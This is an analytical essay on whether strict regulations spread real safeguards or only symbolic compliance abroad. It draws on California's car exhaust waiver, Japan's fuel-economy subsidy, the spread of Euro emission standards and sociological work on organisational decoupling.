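# Does applying the strictest regulation worldwide spread real safeguards or compliance theater? Evidence from cars, chemicals, privacy and AI

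## How a strict rule spreads, and how compliance can be empty

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through market forces, without any agreement by other countries. The idea grew out of the California effect, in which a large jurisdiction's strict standards lead firms and governments elsewhere to raise theirs. That effect is named after California's rules for car exhaust. In both cases, a company that sells in many places may follow the strictest rule it faces even where the law doesn't require it, or other governments may write that rule into their own law. Scholars have reported such effects for food, chemicals, online speech and personal data. Since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, they have asked whether the same will happen with artificial intelligence, where most of the companies that build the most capable models are headquartered outside Europe.

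A firm may also adopt the same policy document in every country where it trades without changing how it works. *Compliance theater*, which scholars call symbolic compliance, means policies, files and audits that satisfy a rule's form without changing the conduct that legislators wanted to change. Anyone who claims that a strict rule has improved the world outside the jurisdiction that made it therefore needs to show that firms changed more than their paperwork in other jurisdictions.

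### From the California effect to the Brussels effect

In the 1990s, public debate about trade and regulation centred on the opposite fear, a "race to the bottom". The model was the competition among American states for corporate charter fees. A corporation can take its charter from any state and do business in all the others, so states relaxed their company law to attract charters, and Delaware won. Critics of free trade expected countries to compete in the same way by relaxing labour and environmental law. Vogel and Kagan (2002) reviewed the research in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* and found little support for this. Strict environmental rules, for instance, had hardly influenced where firms chose to build.

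David Vogel, a political scientist, had already named the contrary pattern in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. In Vogel and Kagan's version, foreign firms must redesign their exports to sell in a rich market with strict rules. Once they have paid for the redesign, they have reasons to want the same rule at home, because it would let them make more units of a single design and force rivals who sell only at home to make the same investment. So the exporters lobby their own government for the stricter rule, often alongside environmental groups with quite different motives.

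The last step in that story is *de jure* spread, in which other governments enact a similar rule. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, points out that Vogel did not suggest that California's rules led carmakers to redesign the cars they sold in states without such rules, though many later writers tell the story that way. Frankenreiter quotes the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, who wrote in 2006 that General Motors would build to the Californian standard for the entire United States because building one version of a car is cheaper than building two. That is *de facto* spread, in which firms apply a rule where no law requires it. The difference matters for evidence because, if every state has copied California's limit, we can't learn from clean cars there what carmakers would have done without a legal requirement.

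Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, focused on de facto spread. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU exports its standards without treaties or other nations' cooperation, and a 2020 book of the same name extended the argument. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the original article, described how firms adjust to EU rules first, and some then lobby their home governments to adopt those rules so that domestic competitors carry the same costs. Often the second step never happens, and much of a country's business follows EU rules while its own laws stay the same. Bradford stresses that these firms are reluctant. They would often prefer a different rule, but they adjust because losing European customers would cost them more.

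Besides lobbying, rules also spread when governments copy them. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) says that EU laws are detailed and exist in many languages, so a government with a small civil service can copy them with little work.

People have since come to use the phrase "Brussels effect" loosely. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four meanings: EU laws that bind companies abroad, foreign legislatures that copy EU laws, companies that voluntarily adopt EU rules, and international agreements or technical standards that include EU policies. Counting the first is the most likely to overstate how far EU rules have spread, because an American company that follows EU law in its dealings with Europeans is only doing what the law requires. It spreads the rule only if it treats other people the same way.

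### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford names five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules can govern trade elsewhere.

The first factor is *market size* relative to the firm's other options. A firm can afford to leave the European market only if it earns little of its revenue there. Bradford's example is the EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which limits toxic metals and covers recyclable parts. It had little effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars to the EU, but a real effect on Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sold many.

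*Regulatory capacity* means having officials with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them, as a last resort by barring them from the market. Bradford uses it to explain why fast-growing Asian economies did not yet set global standards. It is the most important of the five conditions for the question of empty compliance, because an authority that cannot tell real safeguards from those that exist only on paper will spread only paperwork to other countries.

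A *preference for strict rules* matters because a product that meets the strict rule will usually meet the lax one too. Frankenreiter calls such rules "nested". When rules are not nested, for example because two countries each restrict a different ingredient more tightly, a firm that wants to sell one product in both has to meet the stricter limit on each ingredient. That combination may be stricter than what either legislature chose. Jurisdictions other than the EU can also set global norms. According to Bradford, the United States did so in consumer and environmental regulation until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted.

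The targets must also be *inelastic*, meaning unable to move. A European tax on financial transactions could push trading to other financial centres because capital can move, whereas consumers stay where they live.

These four conditions only get a firm to comply inside Europe. The firm follows the rule abroad as well when a fifth condition, *non-divisibility*, holds, meaning that keeping separate standards for separate markets is impossible or unprofitable. Bradford distinguishes three sources of non-divisibility. The first is legal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it. The second is technical. A farmer who grows both genetically modified and conventional crops, for example, must stop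 pollen drifting between the fields and keep separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. The third is economic. A firm could make different products for different markets, but a second production line would be too expensive because it gives up economies of scale.

Bradford has said that this condition matters most to the theory's analysis, and it is also the hardest to check in advance. Bradford's own counter-examples include minimum wages, which a multinational can easily vary by country, and car emissions, where manufacturers met different regional standards with different technologies. Divisibility also changes over time. Bradford allowed in 2014 that technical barriers to separating internet users by region might fall, and Frankenreiter argues that location-detecting software has already removed most of them. The five conditions are therefore a good guide to where spread could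 happen, but predicting whether it will happen requires an estimate of what separation costs.

### Three routes that look alike from outside

Frankenreiter's main theoretical complaint is that scholars lump together several reasons a company might adopt the strict rule everywhere. An invented example shows why the reasons matter. Widget Inc. sells plastic widgets in two neighbouring jurisdictions, East Atlantica and Columbiana. Some people think the plastic is a health hazard. East Atlantica passes a law that allows only steel widgets, which cost more to make and have no other advantage. Columbiana passes no such law, and its consumers will not pay extra for steel.

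The company could sell steel in one place and plastic in the other, but if running both lines in one factory raises costs enough, it will switch to steel everywhere. The rule then spreads through the *cost of differentiation*, which is what a firm pays to keep separate versions of a product or practice for different jurisdictions. Columbiana's consumers now pay for a safeguard they did not want, and their legislators never had a say. The mechanism does not favour good rules over bad ones. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter notes that the same cost calculation could lead an online service to extend one country's censorship to all its users.

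If many people in Columbiana instead prefer steel and are willing to pay for it, the company may sell steel there even if separate lines cost nothing. This is *voluntary adoption*. Frankenreiter offers three possible reasons why the company waited for a law in the country next door. Buyers may have had no way to tell a safe widget from an unsafe one until they could rely on a regulator's requirement. The law may have drawn their attention to the hazard. Or the main expense may have been the one-off redesign, which was not worth paying for to serve Columbiana's customers alone, but which the company had to pay for anyway once East Atlantica required steel.

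Or Columbiana's legislature may *copy the law*. Schneiberg and Bartley's (2008) review of research on regulation also distinguishes market-driven "trading up" from the spread of rules between governments. Columbiana can amend its copy of the law. Copying also gives it a regulator of its own that can inspect widgets, which the other two routes do not.

Bradford's account is broader than Frankenreiter's cost-based category. In the 2021 interview, Bradford includes firms that could divide their production but keep one standard to maintain a uniform brand, or because they do not want to tell some customers that their interests count for less than those of Europeans. Frankenreiter's category is better, at least for forecasting, because a firm that upgraded to avoid an expensive second production line will keep to the strict version for as long as the line stays expensive, while one that upgraded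 to please customers can drop the upgrade when they lose interest.

### A model of the choice

Frankenreiter's condition for the cost-based route is that the savings from treating everyone alike exceed the added cost of compliance. A small extension covers voluntary adoption as well. Take a firm that has already decided to stay in the strict market. It will use one strict version worldwide if

(c − b) × N < F

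where c is the extra cost of making one unit to the strict standard, b is the extra revenue that unit earns because buyers value the standard, N is the number of units sold outside the strict market, and F is the cost of keeping a second, laxer version.

Let c be €40 and F €50 million. The choice then depends on N and b:

| Units sold elsewhere (N) | Extra revenue per unit (b) | Net cost of upgrading them | Cheaper choice |
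|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | €10 | €30 million | One strict version |
| 2 million | €10 | €60 million | Two versions |
| 2 million | €20 | €40 million | One strict version |
| 2 million | €45 | −€10 million | One strict version, even if F were zero |

When b is €10, the firm switches to two versions at about 1.67 million units. In the last row, adoption is purely voluntary. Customers pay more for the upgrade than it costs, so the expense of a second version doesn't affect the decision.

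A firm with large sales outside the strict market is *less* likely to upgrade the products it sells there, because F is spread over more units while the cost of upgrading grows with each one. Frankenreiter therefore expects small firms to follow the strictest rule more often than big ones, other things equal, and expects the same of firms that earn most of their revenue in the strict market. This is awkward for the literature, which relies heavily on two large firms, Google and Facebook.

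The result weakens if a split also raises the cost of every unit. Suppose two shorter production runs add €15 to each unit sold elsewhere. The laxer version then saves €15 a unit instead of €30, and the switching point doubles to about 3.3 million. Because c includes only costs that recur with each unit, it is close to zero if nearly all the expense is a one-off redesign, and the firm then has little reason to withhold the improvement from any customers.

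### When paper is cheaper

The inequality assumes that the firm really meets the strict standard in the strict market. It may not. Suppose it can save a sum by producing the documents and skipping the substance. A firm that cares only about money will choose paper when

money saved > chance of detection × penalty.

If a firm saves €30 million by complying only on paper and risks a €200 million fine, a 5% chance of detection makes the expected penalty €10 million, so paper compliance is cheaper. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is €40 million and real compliance is cheaper. The break-even point is 15%. Doubling the maximum fine in the statute lowers it to 7.5%, but only if the authority will impose the larger fine.

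This test leaves out some pressures towards real compliance. A scandal can drive away customers and staff on top of any fine, and engineers, doctors or lawyers may refuse to sign off on work that their profession regards as shoddy. The test also leaves out a pressure the other way, which is that a firm can make detection less likely. An inspector who starts from the file is less likely to look further if the file is good, so spending on paperwork can lower the risk of being caught as well as save the cost of the safeguard. Finally, the test assumes that firms choose empty compliance, though it is often not deliberate.

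Together, the two inequalities suggest that a strict rule is less likely to change companies' conduct abroad than their documents. East Atlantica's inspectors have no authority over widgets sold in Columbiana, so the expected penalty for empty compliance there is close to zero. Columbiana's customers are protected because the steel widget is the same object in both places. Nothing similar makes a company keep a promise about how it handles data or tests a product, although local law sometimes does. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

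A company that has a safety policy for Europe can also publish it worldwide at almost no extra cost per customer, so c is near zero for the document even when c is large for the safeguards it describes. Firms do hold back when a document creates rights that people can use, and most of the American websites in Frankenreiter's data reserved some protections for Europeans. But companies can publish a statement everywhere at once when it commits them to little, so its presence in a hundred countries is weak evidence that anything changed there.

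### Ceremony and decoupling

Sociologists were studying empty compliance well before anyone wrote about the Brussels effect. Researchers kept finding that staff in schools, hospitals and firms broke the rules, that nobody carried out the decisions and that evaluations were too vague to control anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why these organisations still kept departments, job titles and written procedures, which the textbook view held were there to coordinate the work.

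Meyer and Rowan answered that the structures win *legitimacy*. People come to expect a responsible organisation to have certain offices and procedures, and an organisation that adopts them gains funding, trust and a defence against charges of negligence, whether or not they work. But the official procedures often fit the actual job badly, and close inspection would put this on record. Organisations therefore separate the formal structure from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. They leave the structure in place, let staff do the work informally, and keep inspection light. They also make their goals too vague for anyone to fail. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their goal as treating patients rather than curing them, and avoid collecting figures on cure rates. Decoupling depends on a "logic of confidence", a shared habit of assuming that everyone is acting in good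 faith.

How empty compliance can become depends on whether outsiders can judge the product. A customer or a government can inspect a car and reject it, but it is harder to discredit a high school graduate through legal action. Meyer and Rowan add that outsiders' ability to judge is partly a matter of convention. They write that American schools once gave specific training, which people judged by strict criteria, and later moved to vaguer services, which people judge by certificates. An industry may have good reason to want to be judged by certificates too.

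The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the argument to law in a 1992 article on legal ambiguity and symbolic structures. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating visible signs of attention to the law, such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Edelman traced their spread in a survey of 346 organisations, and later argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment. If so, the regulated firms helped define compliance, and the chance of detection in the second inequality falls towards zero because courts are looking for the structures that firms have built.

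Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that scholars had been looking for only one kind of gap, *policy–practice decoupling*, in which a firm writes a rule and ignores it. In *means–ends decoupling*, the firm follows its policy but does not get the result the policy was meant to produce. For example, a factory might give every worker the safety course its policy promises and still have as many injuries as before. An auditor who checks whether the course took place would find nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell hold that this second kind has become the more common and consequential of the two, as pressure for transparency has pushed organisations to do what they say. They expect it to lead to increasingly complex internal structures, constant reform, and money diverted from the organisation's main purpose. It also makes regulation harder, because detailed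 checklists with heavy penalties can get firms to follow their policies but worsen means–ends decoupling if they tie firms to measures that do not suit the problem.

Compliance can be empty without anyone intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the response was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without a plan. A fine may deter a deliberate response, but it does less when head office wrote a policy and each subsidiary interpreted it in its own way.

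The same structures may also lead to real compliance. A company that sets up a compliance office to satisfy a regulator has to hire someone to run it, and that person may believe in the job. The office needs records, so other departments begin to collect information nobody had collected before. Employees learn the policy and complain when the company breaks it, and journalists and courts can hold the company to it. Meyer and Rowan's theory allows for some of this. They write that people who publicly commit themselves to the official structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage".

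Under both readings, firms mostly produce documents in the early days of a rule. The readings differ on what happens over the following years. Which one holds in a given firm probably depends on who has to act on the document. If a policy requires a named manager to stop a shipment when a test fails, each failed test makes it visible whether the manager follows the policy, whereas a commitment to "take safety seriously" creates no such occasions.

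### Performance standards and management-based rules

The outcome depends partly on the type of rule legislators write. A *performance standard* sets a measurable result, such as grams of pollutant per kilometre, and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A *management-based rule* requires a firm to plan, assess and document its own risks, and leaves the choice of measures largely to the firm. This second type makes sense when legislators don't know which measures work, when the right measures differ from one plant to the next, or when the harm is so rare that no one can measure a firm's performance until it is too late. For example, a nuclear operator may have had no accidents in ten years because it was careful or because it was lucky.

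Under a performance standard, the authority or anyone else with the equipment can test the product, including a unit bought in a country with no standard. The chance of detecting a violation can therefore be high, and people can check claims that the standard has spread. But engineers can design for test conditions and neglect ordinary use, so the standard works only to the extent that the test resembles ordinary use.

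Under a management-based rule, the inspector mostly sees what the firm has written, so the result is hard to inspect, as it is for Meyer and Rowan's graduate but not for their car. This makes it harder to detect either kind of decoupling, in which the firm doesn't follow its plan or the plan doesn't reduce the risk. The documents are also the part that costs least to extend abroad. The model therefore suggests that a costly performance standard should often stop at the border, but that where it does spread, the required conduct spreads with it. A management-based rule should spread more easily but change conduct less in each country it reaches, unless the authority does more than read documents. It can test the product itself, ask for the records that staff make as they work, or question the people named in the plan. Each of these costs more than checking that a plan exists and requires staff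 who understand the work well enough to know what to ask.

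## California's car exhaust standards

California limits car exhaust in grams of pollutant per mile. Because these limits are performance standards, they are a good test of whether a strict rule changes products in places where it does not apply. For much of their history, they spread mainly through law. Carmakers sold cleaner cars in California and dirtier ones elsewhere until other governments adopted similar limits.

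### The waiver and section 177

In 1952 the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit discovered that hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from vehicles contribute to smog. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, dates California's first limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from car exhaust to the 1966 model year, and the first federal limits to 1968.

If every state had set its own exhaust standards, carmakers could have faced fifty different rules. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting such standards for new cars, except those that had adopted their own before 30 March 1966. Only California had. Under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, California asks the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a *waiver* of the ban when it adopts new standards. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards to be,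 taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones; that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions"; or that they conflict with the Act's requirements, for example by giving carmakers too little time to develop the technology.

In 1977 Congress added section 177, which allows other states to adopt California's standards. Those states must copy the standards exactly, give carmakers at least two years' notice, and wait for California to get its waiver. They also may not do anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the Californian and the federal one. So a carmaker never faces more than two sets of limits, however many states adopt California's.

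When some states adopt California's rule, carmakers can also find it cheaper to meet that rule in the states that haven't. Suppose a carmaker saves $30 on each car it builds to the looser federal limit, but maintaining a second version costs $50 million a year. If it sells 2 million cars a year outside California, it saves $60 million, so it keeps both versions. If states that buy 500,000 of those cars then adopt California's rule, the saving on the remaining 1.5 million falls to $45 million, and it is cheaper to build every car to the strict limit.

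Carmakers made roughly this kind of bargain in the 1990s, when several north-eastern states were adopting California's rules or preparing to. Under the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, they agreed to sell cars that were cleaner than federal law required, in eight states from the 1999 model year and nationally from 2001.

The federal government has copied California too. In 2004 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, limited greenhouse gases from cars through 2016. Opponents lost in court after arguing that states had no power to regulate fuel economy, which is closely tied to carbon dioxide emissions. In 2009, according to Access Magazine's *New Automobile Regulations* (2015), the federal government adopted California's target of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, so federal law then required cleaner cars in every state.

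### Separate cars for California

For two model years, when California limited exhaust emissions and the federal government did not, carmakers sold cleaner cars in California and left the rest of the country's cars as they were, although they knew how to build the cleaner ones. For model years 1957 to 1971, Jacobsen and colleagues used a 1973 study that had tested about 1,000 used vehicles in five cities. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from California cars fell once the state's limits began in 1966. Emissions from cars in the other cities did not fall similarly until the federal limits began in 1968.

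This fits poorly with Goldsmith and Wu's account of General Motors, but it is what the cost model predicts when a state has a modest share of national sales and buyers elsewhere will not pay for the upgrade. Jacobsen and colleagues found no evidence that buyers value lower air-pollution emissions from their cars or even know how much their cars emit. Carmakers kept building separate versions for decades, and the one sold outside California became known as the "49-state car".

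Later data are less clear because the records from the 1980s do not separate Californian vehicles from federal ones. California gradually tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides from trucks between 1982 and 1987, while the EPA waited until 1987 to tighten its own. Average emissions from new trucks fell during those years, but this could be because California's trucks got cleaner, because carmakers sold some of the cleaner trucks outside California, or both.

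### Whether the limits cleaned up real cars

Spreading a standard through law is useful only if the law works. Jacobsen and colleagues collected test results for nearly every new car and light truck sold in the United States from 1972 to 2020, earlier tests from 1957 to 1971, and 65 million records from used vehicles. New vehicles' per-mile emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides each fell by more than 99% after regulation began. Carbon monoxide emissions fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to 0.5 in 2020.

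Cars might have become cleaner anyway as engineering improved. To separate the effect of the limits from that of time, the economists first compared California with the other states in the years around the earliest standards, using an equation of this form:

ln(emission rate) = β × ln(standard) + a constant for each pollutant and region + a constant for each model year

The constants absorb lasting differences between California and the rest, and anything that affected all cars in a given year. β then measures the *elasticity* of emissions with respect to the standard. The preferred estimate was 0.80, which means that a limit 10% lower reduced emissions by about 8%. Emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which no standard yet covered, rose slightly when the first limits began. A general improvement in engines would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

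This comparison is weak evidence on its own. When the economists looked at each pollutant separately, the elasticity was 0.46 for carbon monoxide and only 0.22 for hydrocarbons, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The case for the standards depends at least as much on other comparisons from later years. Between 1982 and 2000, regulators tightened the limits for cars and trucks at different times, and emissions followed the limits with an elasticity of 0.54 in tests of new vehicles and 0.86 in about 17 million readings from used ones. For model years 2000 to 2010, the economists checked whether a vehicle's test result when new predicted its emissions in use, and found elasticities of around 0.5.

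They conclude from this that the elasticity is between 0.5 and 1.0, meaning that exhaust standards caused 50% to 100% of the fall in emission rates. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect for a single kind of regulation.

The used-vehicle tests also help show whether the standards produced compliance theater, because a carmaker that cared only about passing the official test would have little reason to build cars that stayed clean for years. Regulators check cars again several years after sale and can order a recall. Between 1975 and 2008, recalls covered 80 million vehicles, about 16% of those sold, though some were for minor matters. Carmakers responded by leaving a margin, so new vehicles typically emitted about half the limit. Volkswagen later showed that the system could be cheated, but for most pollutants and most years the limits changed what cars emitted.

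### Whether other states follow California more generally

Section 177 makes California's car rules easy to copy, so a state could adopt them without following California on other environmental policies. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, tested whether California influences other states' environmental policies more broadly. They used data on each state's overall pollution abatement costs from 1977 to 1994, and a model of *yardstick competition*, in which states take into account the costs that other states impose when setting their own policies. If California led, higher abatement costs there should have raised costs elsewhere. They found "at best a minor role" for California, and its immediate neighbours did not appear to use it as a guide.

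This does not contradict Jacobsen and colleagues, who asked whether a car gets cleaner when the limit that applies to it gets tighter, whereas Fredriksson and Millimet asked whether one state's policies make other states' policies stricter. Exhaust limits could work in every state that has them even if no state follows California on anything else. Jacobsen and colleagues could make their earliest comparison only because carmakers did not sell the Californian car everywhere in 1966. Otherwise there would have been no dirtier cars to compare it with.

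The broader finding counts against treating cars as typical. A company can run a clean plant in California and a dirtier one in Nevada without complicating its production. Factory rules also have no general equivalent of section 177, which lets other states adopt California's car standards only if they copy them exactly. Abatement costs are an imperfect measure of strictness, since a state can copy a rule that costs its industries little, but a strong California effect across all environmental policy should have shown up in them.

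### A Japanese subsidy and American cars

A policy's effects can still spread abroad through shared car designs, as a recent study found. From 2009 the Japanese government paid buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a new car if its fuel economy beat a target for its weight. American buyers did not receive the subsidy, but *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) found that it made cars sold in the United States more efficient.

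The study compared 94 models that Japanese carmakers sold in both Japan and the United States with 42 that the same companies sold in the United States but not in Japan. Before Japan's subsidy, fuel economy in the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, it improved more in the models sold in both countries, by 8.65% in the main estimate. Petrol prices and American policy are unlikely to explain the gap, because the same companies sold both groups to the same American buyers. American carmakers, which sold very few cars in Japan and had little reason to seek the subsidy, showed no such effect. The results for Germany and India were similar to those for the United States.

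The gap was larger for models that a company built mostly in one place and shipped to several markets, which points to the cost of differentiation. Ito and colleagues put this into their model as a cost of improving fuel economy that includes the term

γ × (fuel economy in Japan) × (fuel economy in the United States)

and estimated γ to be negative. Improving a model for Japan therefore made it cheaper to improve its American twin. This is a more realistic picture than a choice between one version and two, because it lets a firm carry over part of a change. That is what happened. The same cars improved by an estimated 25.2% in Japan, so about a third of the improvement reached the United States. The third is a rough figure, since the margin of error around the Japanese estimate runs from about zero to more than 50%.

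Even a partial improvement had a large climate benefit, because Americans bought more than twice as many of the affected cars as Japanese buyers did and drove them further. The average vehicle covered 11,218 miles a year in the United States and 3,206 in Japan. In a simulation that also accounted for rival carmakers' reactions, the subsidy saved 0.75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Japan and 2.27 million in the United States. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (2026) estimates that roughly three-quarters of the climate benefit fell outside Japan.

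I would be wary of using this result to interpret California's history. Fuel economy saves owners money, so American buyers were willing to pay for at least some of the improvement, but lower hydrocarbon emissions give them no benefit they can notice. Japan was also a major market for these companies, accounting for 15% to 20% of worldwide sales at most of the large ones.

The number of tonnes saved in the United States is also uncertain. Federal law limits the average fuel consumption of each company's cars, and since 2011 companies have been able to trade compliance credits. Where the limit binds, a company with unusually efficient cars can sell its surplus credits to one whose cars use more fuel. Ito and colleagues left the limit out of their simulation because Japanese carmakers were comfortably within it in 2009. In later years, after the standards tightened, higher fuel use by other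 companies' cars may have offset some of the saving.

### Offsets under a federal average

The same problem arises when a state sets a stricter target on top of a federal one. California's zero-emission vehicle programme requires carmakers to sell a minimum share of plug-in cars. By 2023, 14 other states had adopted it, and together they accounted for a third of the country's new car sales.

Suppose a hypothetical industry sells 100 cars under a federal limit averaging 200 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. With no state target, all 100 are petrol cars that emit 200 grams. If some states then require 10 electric cars, which the EPA counts as zero, the other 90 can emit 222 grams each and the average is still 200. Carmakers sell cleaner cars in the strict states and dirtier ones elsewhere, and national emissions stay the same. They may rise a little, because power stations emit carbon dioxide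 to charge the electric cars. Linn and McConnell (2017) concluded on these grounds that state policies aimed only at new vehicles were unlikely to cut national greenhouse gas emissions in the short run.

Joshua Linn, an economist at the University of Maryland, later argued in *Emissions Standards and Electric Vehicle Targets for Passenger Vehicles* (2023) that this picture leaves out the order in which governments act. In his analysis, the federal limit can change after states set their targets. California set its targets through 2025 about ten years before federal agencies set their 2025 limits. When those agencies consider a tighter limit, they take as given the electric cars that states already require. The tighter limit then costs less to meet, because carmakers have to sell many of the necessary electric cars anyway.

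Linn simulated the market to estimate how much this could matter. According to Linn's summary, moving from the 2016 federal standards to the 2022 ones produced a benefit of $9 billion with California's credit requirement at 10%, and $22 billion with it at 22%. If federal agencies kept their limits fixed, each additional plug-in car cost society at least $15,000. If the state targets led the agencies to tighten fuel economy standards by 15%, the state programme cut carbon dioxide at a cost of $50 to $100 a tonne, comparable to common estimates of the damage a tonne does.

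The simulation shows that federal regulators had a better reason to tighten the rules, but Linn acknowledges that it cannot settle whether they acted on it. The argument also assumes that regulators want the benefits of tighter rules, so it was more persuasive in 2023, when federal limits were getting stricter, than it is now that Congress and the EPA have made it easier to sell petrol cars. However, if a loosened federal limit no longer constrains carmakers, selling electric cars in California does not allow them to sell more cars that use a lot of fuel. A state target would then reduce national emissions, provided that the state still had the power to enforce it.

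### The waiver in 2026

The courts must now decide whether California has that power. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking waivers for the state's newer vehicle rules, including its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. In Vogel's account, firms that have already paid to meet a strict rule want their competitors to face it too. But these carmakers had yet to pay most of the cost, and some of it would recur with every car, so they had more to gain from getting rid of the rule.

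California and other states sued to reverse the repeal. According to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the federal government then sued California on 12 March 2026 to block its zero-emission rules, arguing that they intrude on federal authority over fuel economy.

In June 2026 the EPA also sent Congress four older waivers, one of them from 2009, under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a regulation by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Act generally covers rules, not orders that decide a particular case, so the EPA had to reclassify the waivers as rules to use it (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the move with a preliminary injunction and told the EPA to restore the earlier position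 as far as it could. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reported that if the administration succeeded, California would be indefinitely barred from regulating tailpipe emissions, and a future president could not easily restore the power.

The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). On 4 November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The four older waivers survive under a temporary order, while the newer ones remain revoked unless California wins its separate case.

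The dispute affects other states because section 177 makes their right to copy California's rules depend on California's waiver. Heatmap, a climate news site, counted about a dozen states that had adopted the rules leading to 2035, including Massachusetts, New York and Oregon. When Congress revoked the waiver, those states also lost the legal basis for their rules. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so even a rule that survives in court may lose some of its effect while they wait to learn whether anyone will enforce it.

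Japan's subsidy changed American cars without needing US federal approval, so Congress had no waiver to revoke. But carmakers chose how much of the improvement to carry over, and they left out about two-thirds. By contrast, a state that copied California's standard under section 177 got all of it and could enforce it, for as long as the federal government allowed.

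## Europe's diesel standards and the emissions-test cheating

Outside North America and Japan, most governments that copied a foreign exhaust standard copied Europe's. The EU's limits run from Euro 1, which took effect in 1992, to Euro 6, which reached new diesel cars in 2014. They cap how much carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons, nitrogen oxides and soot a new car may emit per kilometre. Nitrogen oxides harm the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. The EU repeatedly lowered the nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars, but their emissions on the road hardly changed for more than a decade, and regulators who relied on the official test could not see the gap between the limit and actual emissions.

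### How the Euro limits became law elsewhere

American emission limits helped shape Europe's. According to *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013), after the United States adopted strict limits in 1970, Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed the same limits for Europe. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the proposal. Germany pushed for stricter limits again in the 1980s, partly because its voters were worried about acid rain. By then German carmakers were already building cars to meet the American rules, so a stricter European rule would hurt some of their rivals more than it hurt them.

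Saikawa counted the countries whose car emission limits were at least as strict as the first comprehensive ones in Japan, the United States or Europe. There were two in 1976, 46 by 2000 and 67 by 2009, 36 of them developing countries. No international agreement required countries outside the EU to adopt such limits, and all of those that did exported cars. Saikawa's main example is China, whose carmakers sold almost entirely at home until the early 1990s. As more foreign markets adopted limits, firms that had the technology lobbied Beijing for the European standard. The government adopted it in 2000 over strong opposition from domestic firms that lacked the technology. Saikawa's account is based on interviews with 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors.

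By early 2025 most countries required new vehicles to meet at least the equivalent of Euro 4, according to AQMx's *Vehicle emission standards*, a guide for governments. India moved to a Euro 6 equivalent in 2020, and Brazil also has one. Many poorer countries remain at Euro 2 or 3 or have no effective standard, and weak import controls let in old, polluting used cars.

### Car exports and stricter rules at home

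Vogel's theory holds that exporters carry strict rules home with them. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, tested this on up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's standard for petrol cars from 0, for anything weaker than Euro 1, to 4, for the equivalent of Euro 4. They then measured how much each country's car industry depended on strict markets:

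export exposure = sum over all foreign markets of (car and parts exports to that market × strictness of its standard)

A country that sells $2 billion of cars to a market graded 5 and $1 billion to a lax market graded 0 scores 10, while one that sells all $3 billion to the lax market scores 0.

Countries with more exposure had stricter standards in 2008. In the main comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure increased the odds of having a standard one step stricter by 90.2%. For a country with an even chance of having the stricter standard, this would raise the probability to about 66%. The link also held when Perkins and Neumayer followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and compared each one only with itself in other years, which rules out explanations based on lasting differences between countries.

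Foreign investment might have a similar effect, because a multinational that builds clean engines elsewhere has reason to want local rivals held to the same rule. A one-standard-deviation rise in foreign investment in the car industry increased the odds by 44.7%. This finding is much weaker, because it disappeared when Perkins and Neumayer controlled for each economy's general openness to trade and investment. It also did not appear in the comparison over time, which they attribute to gaps in the investment data.

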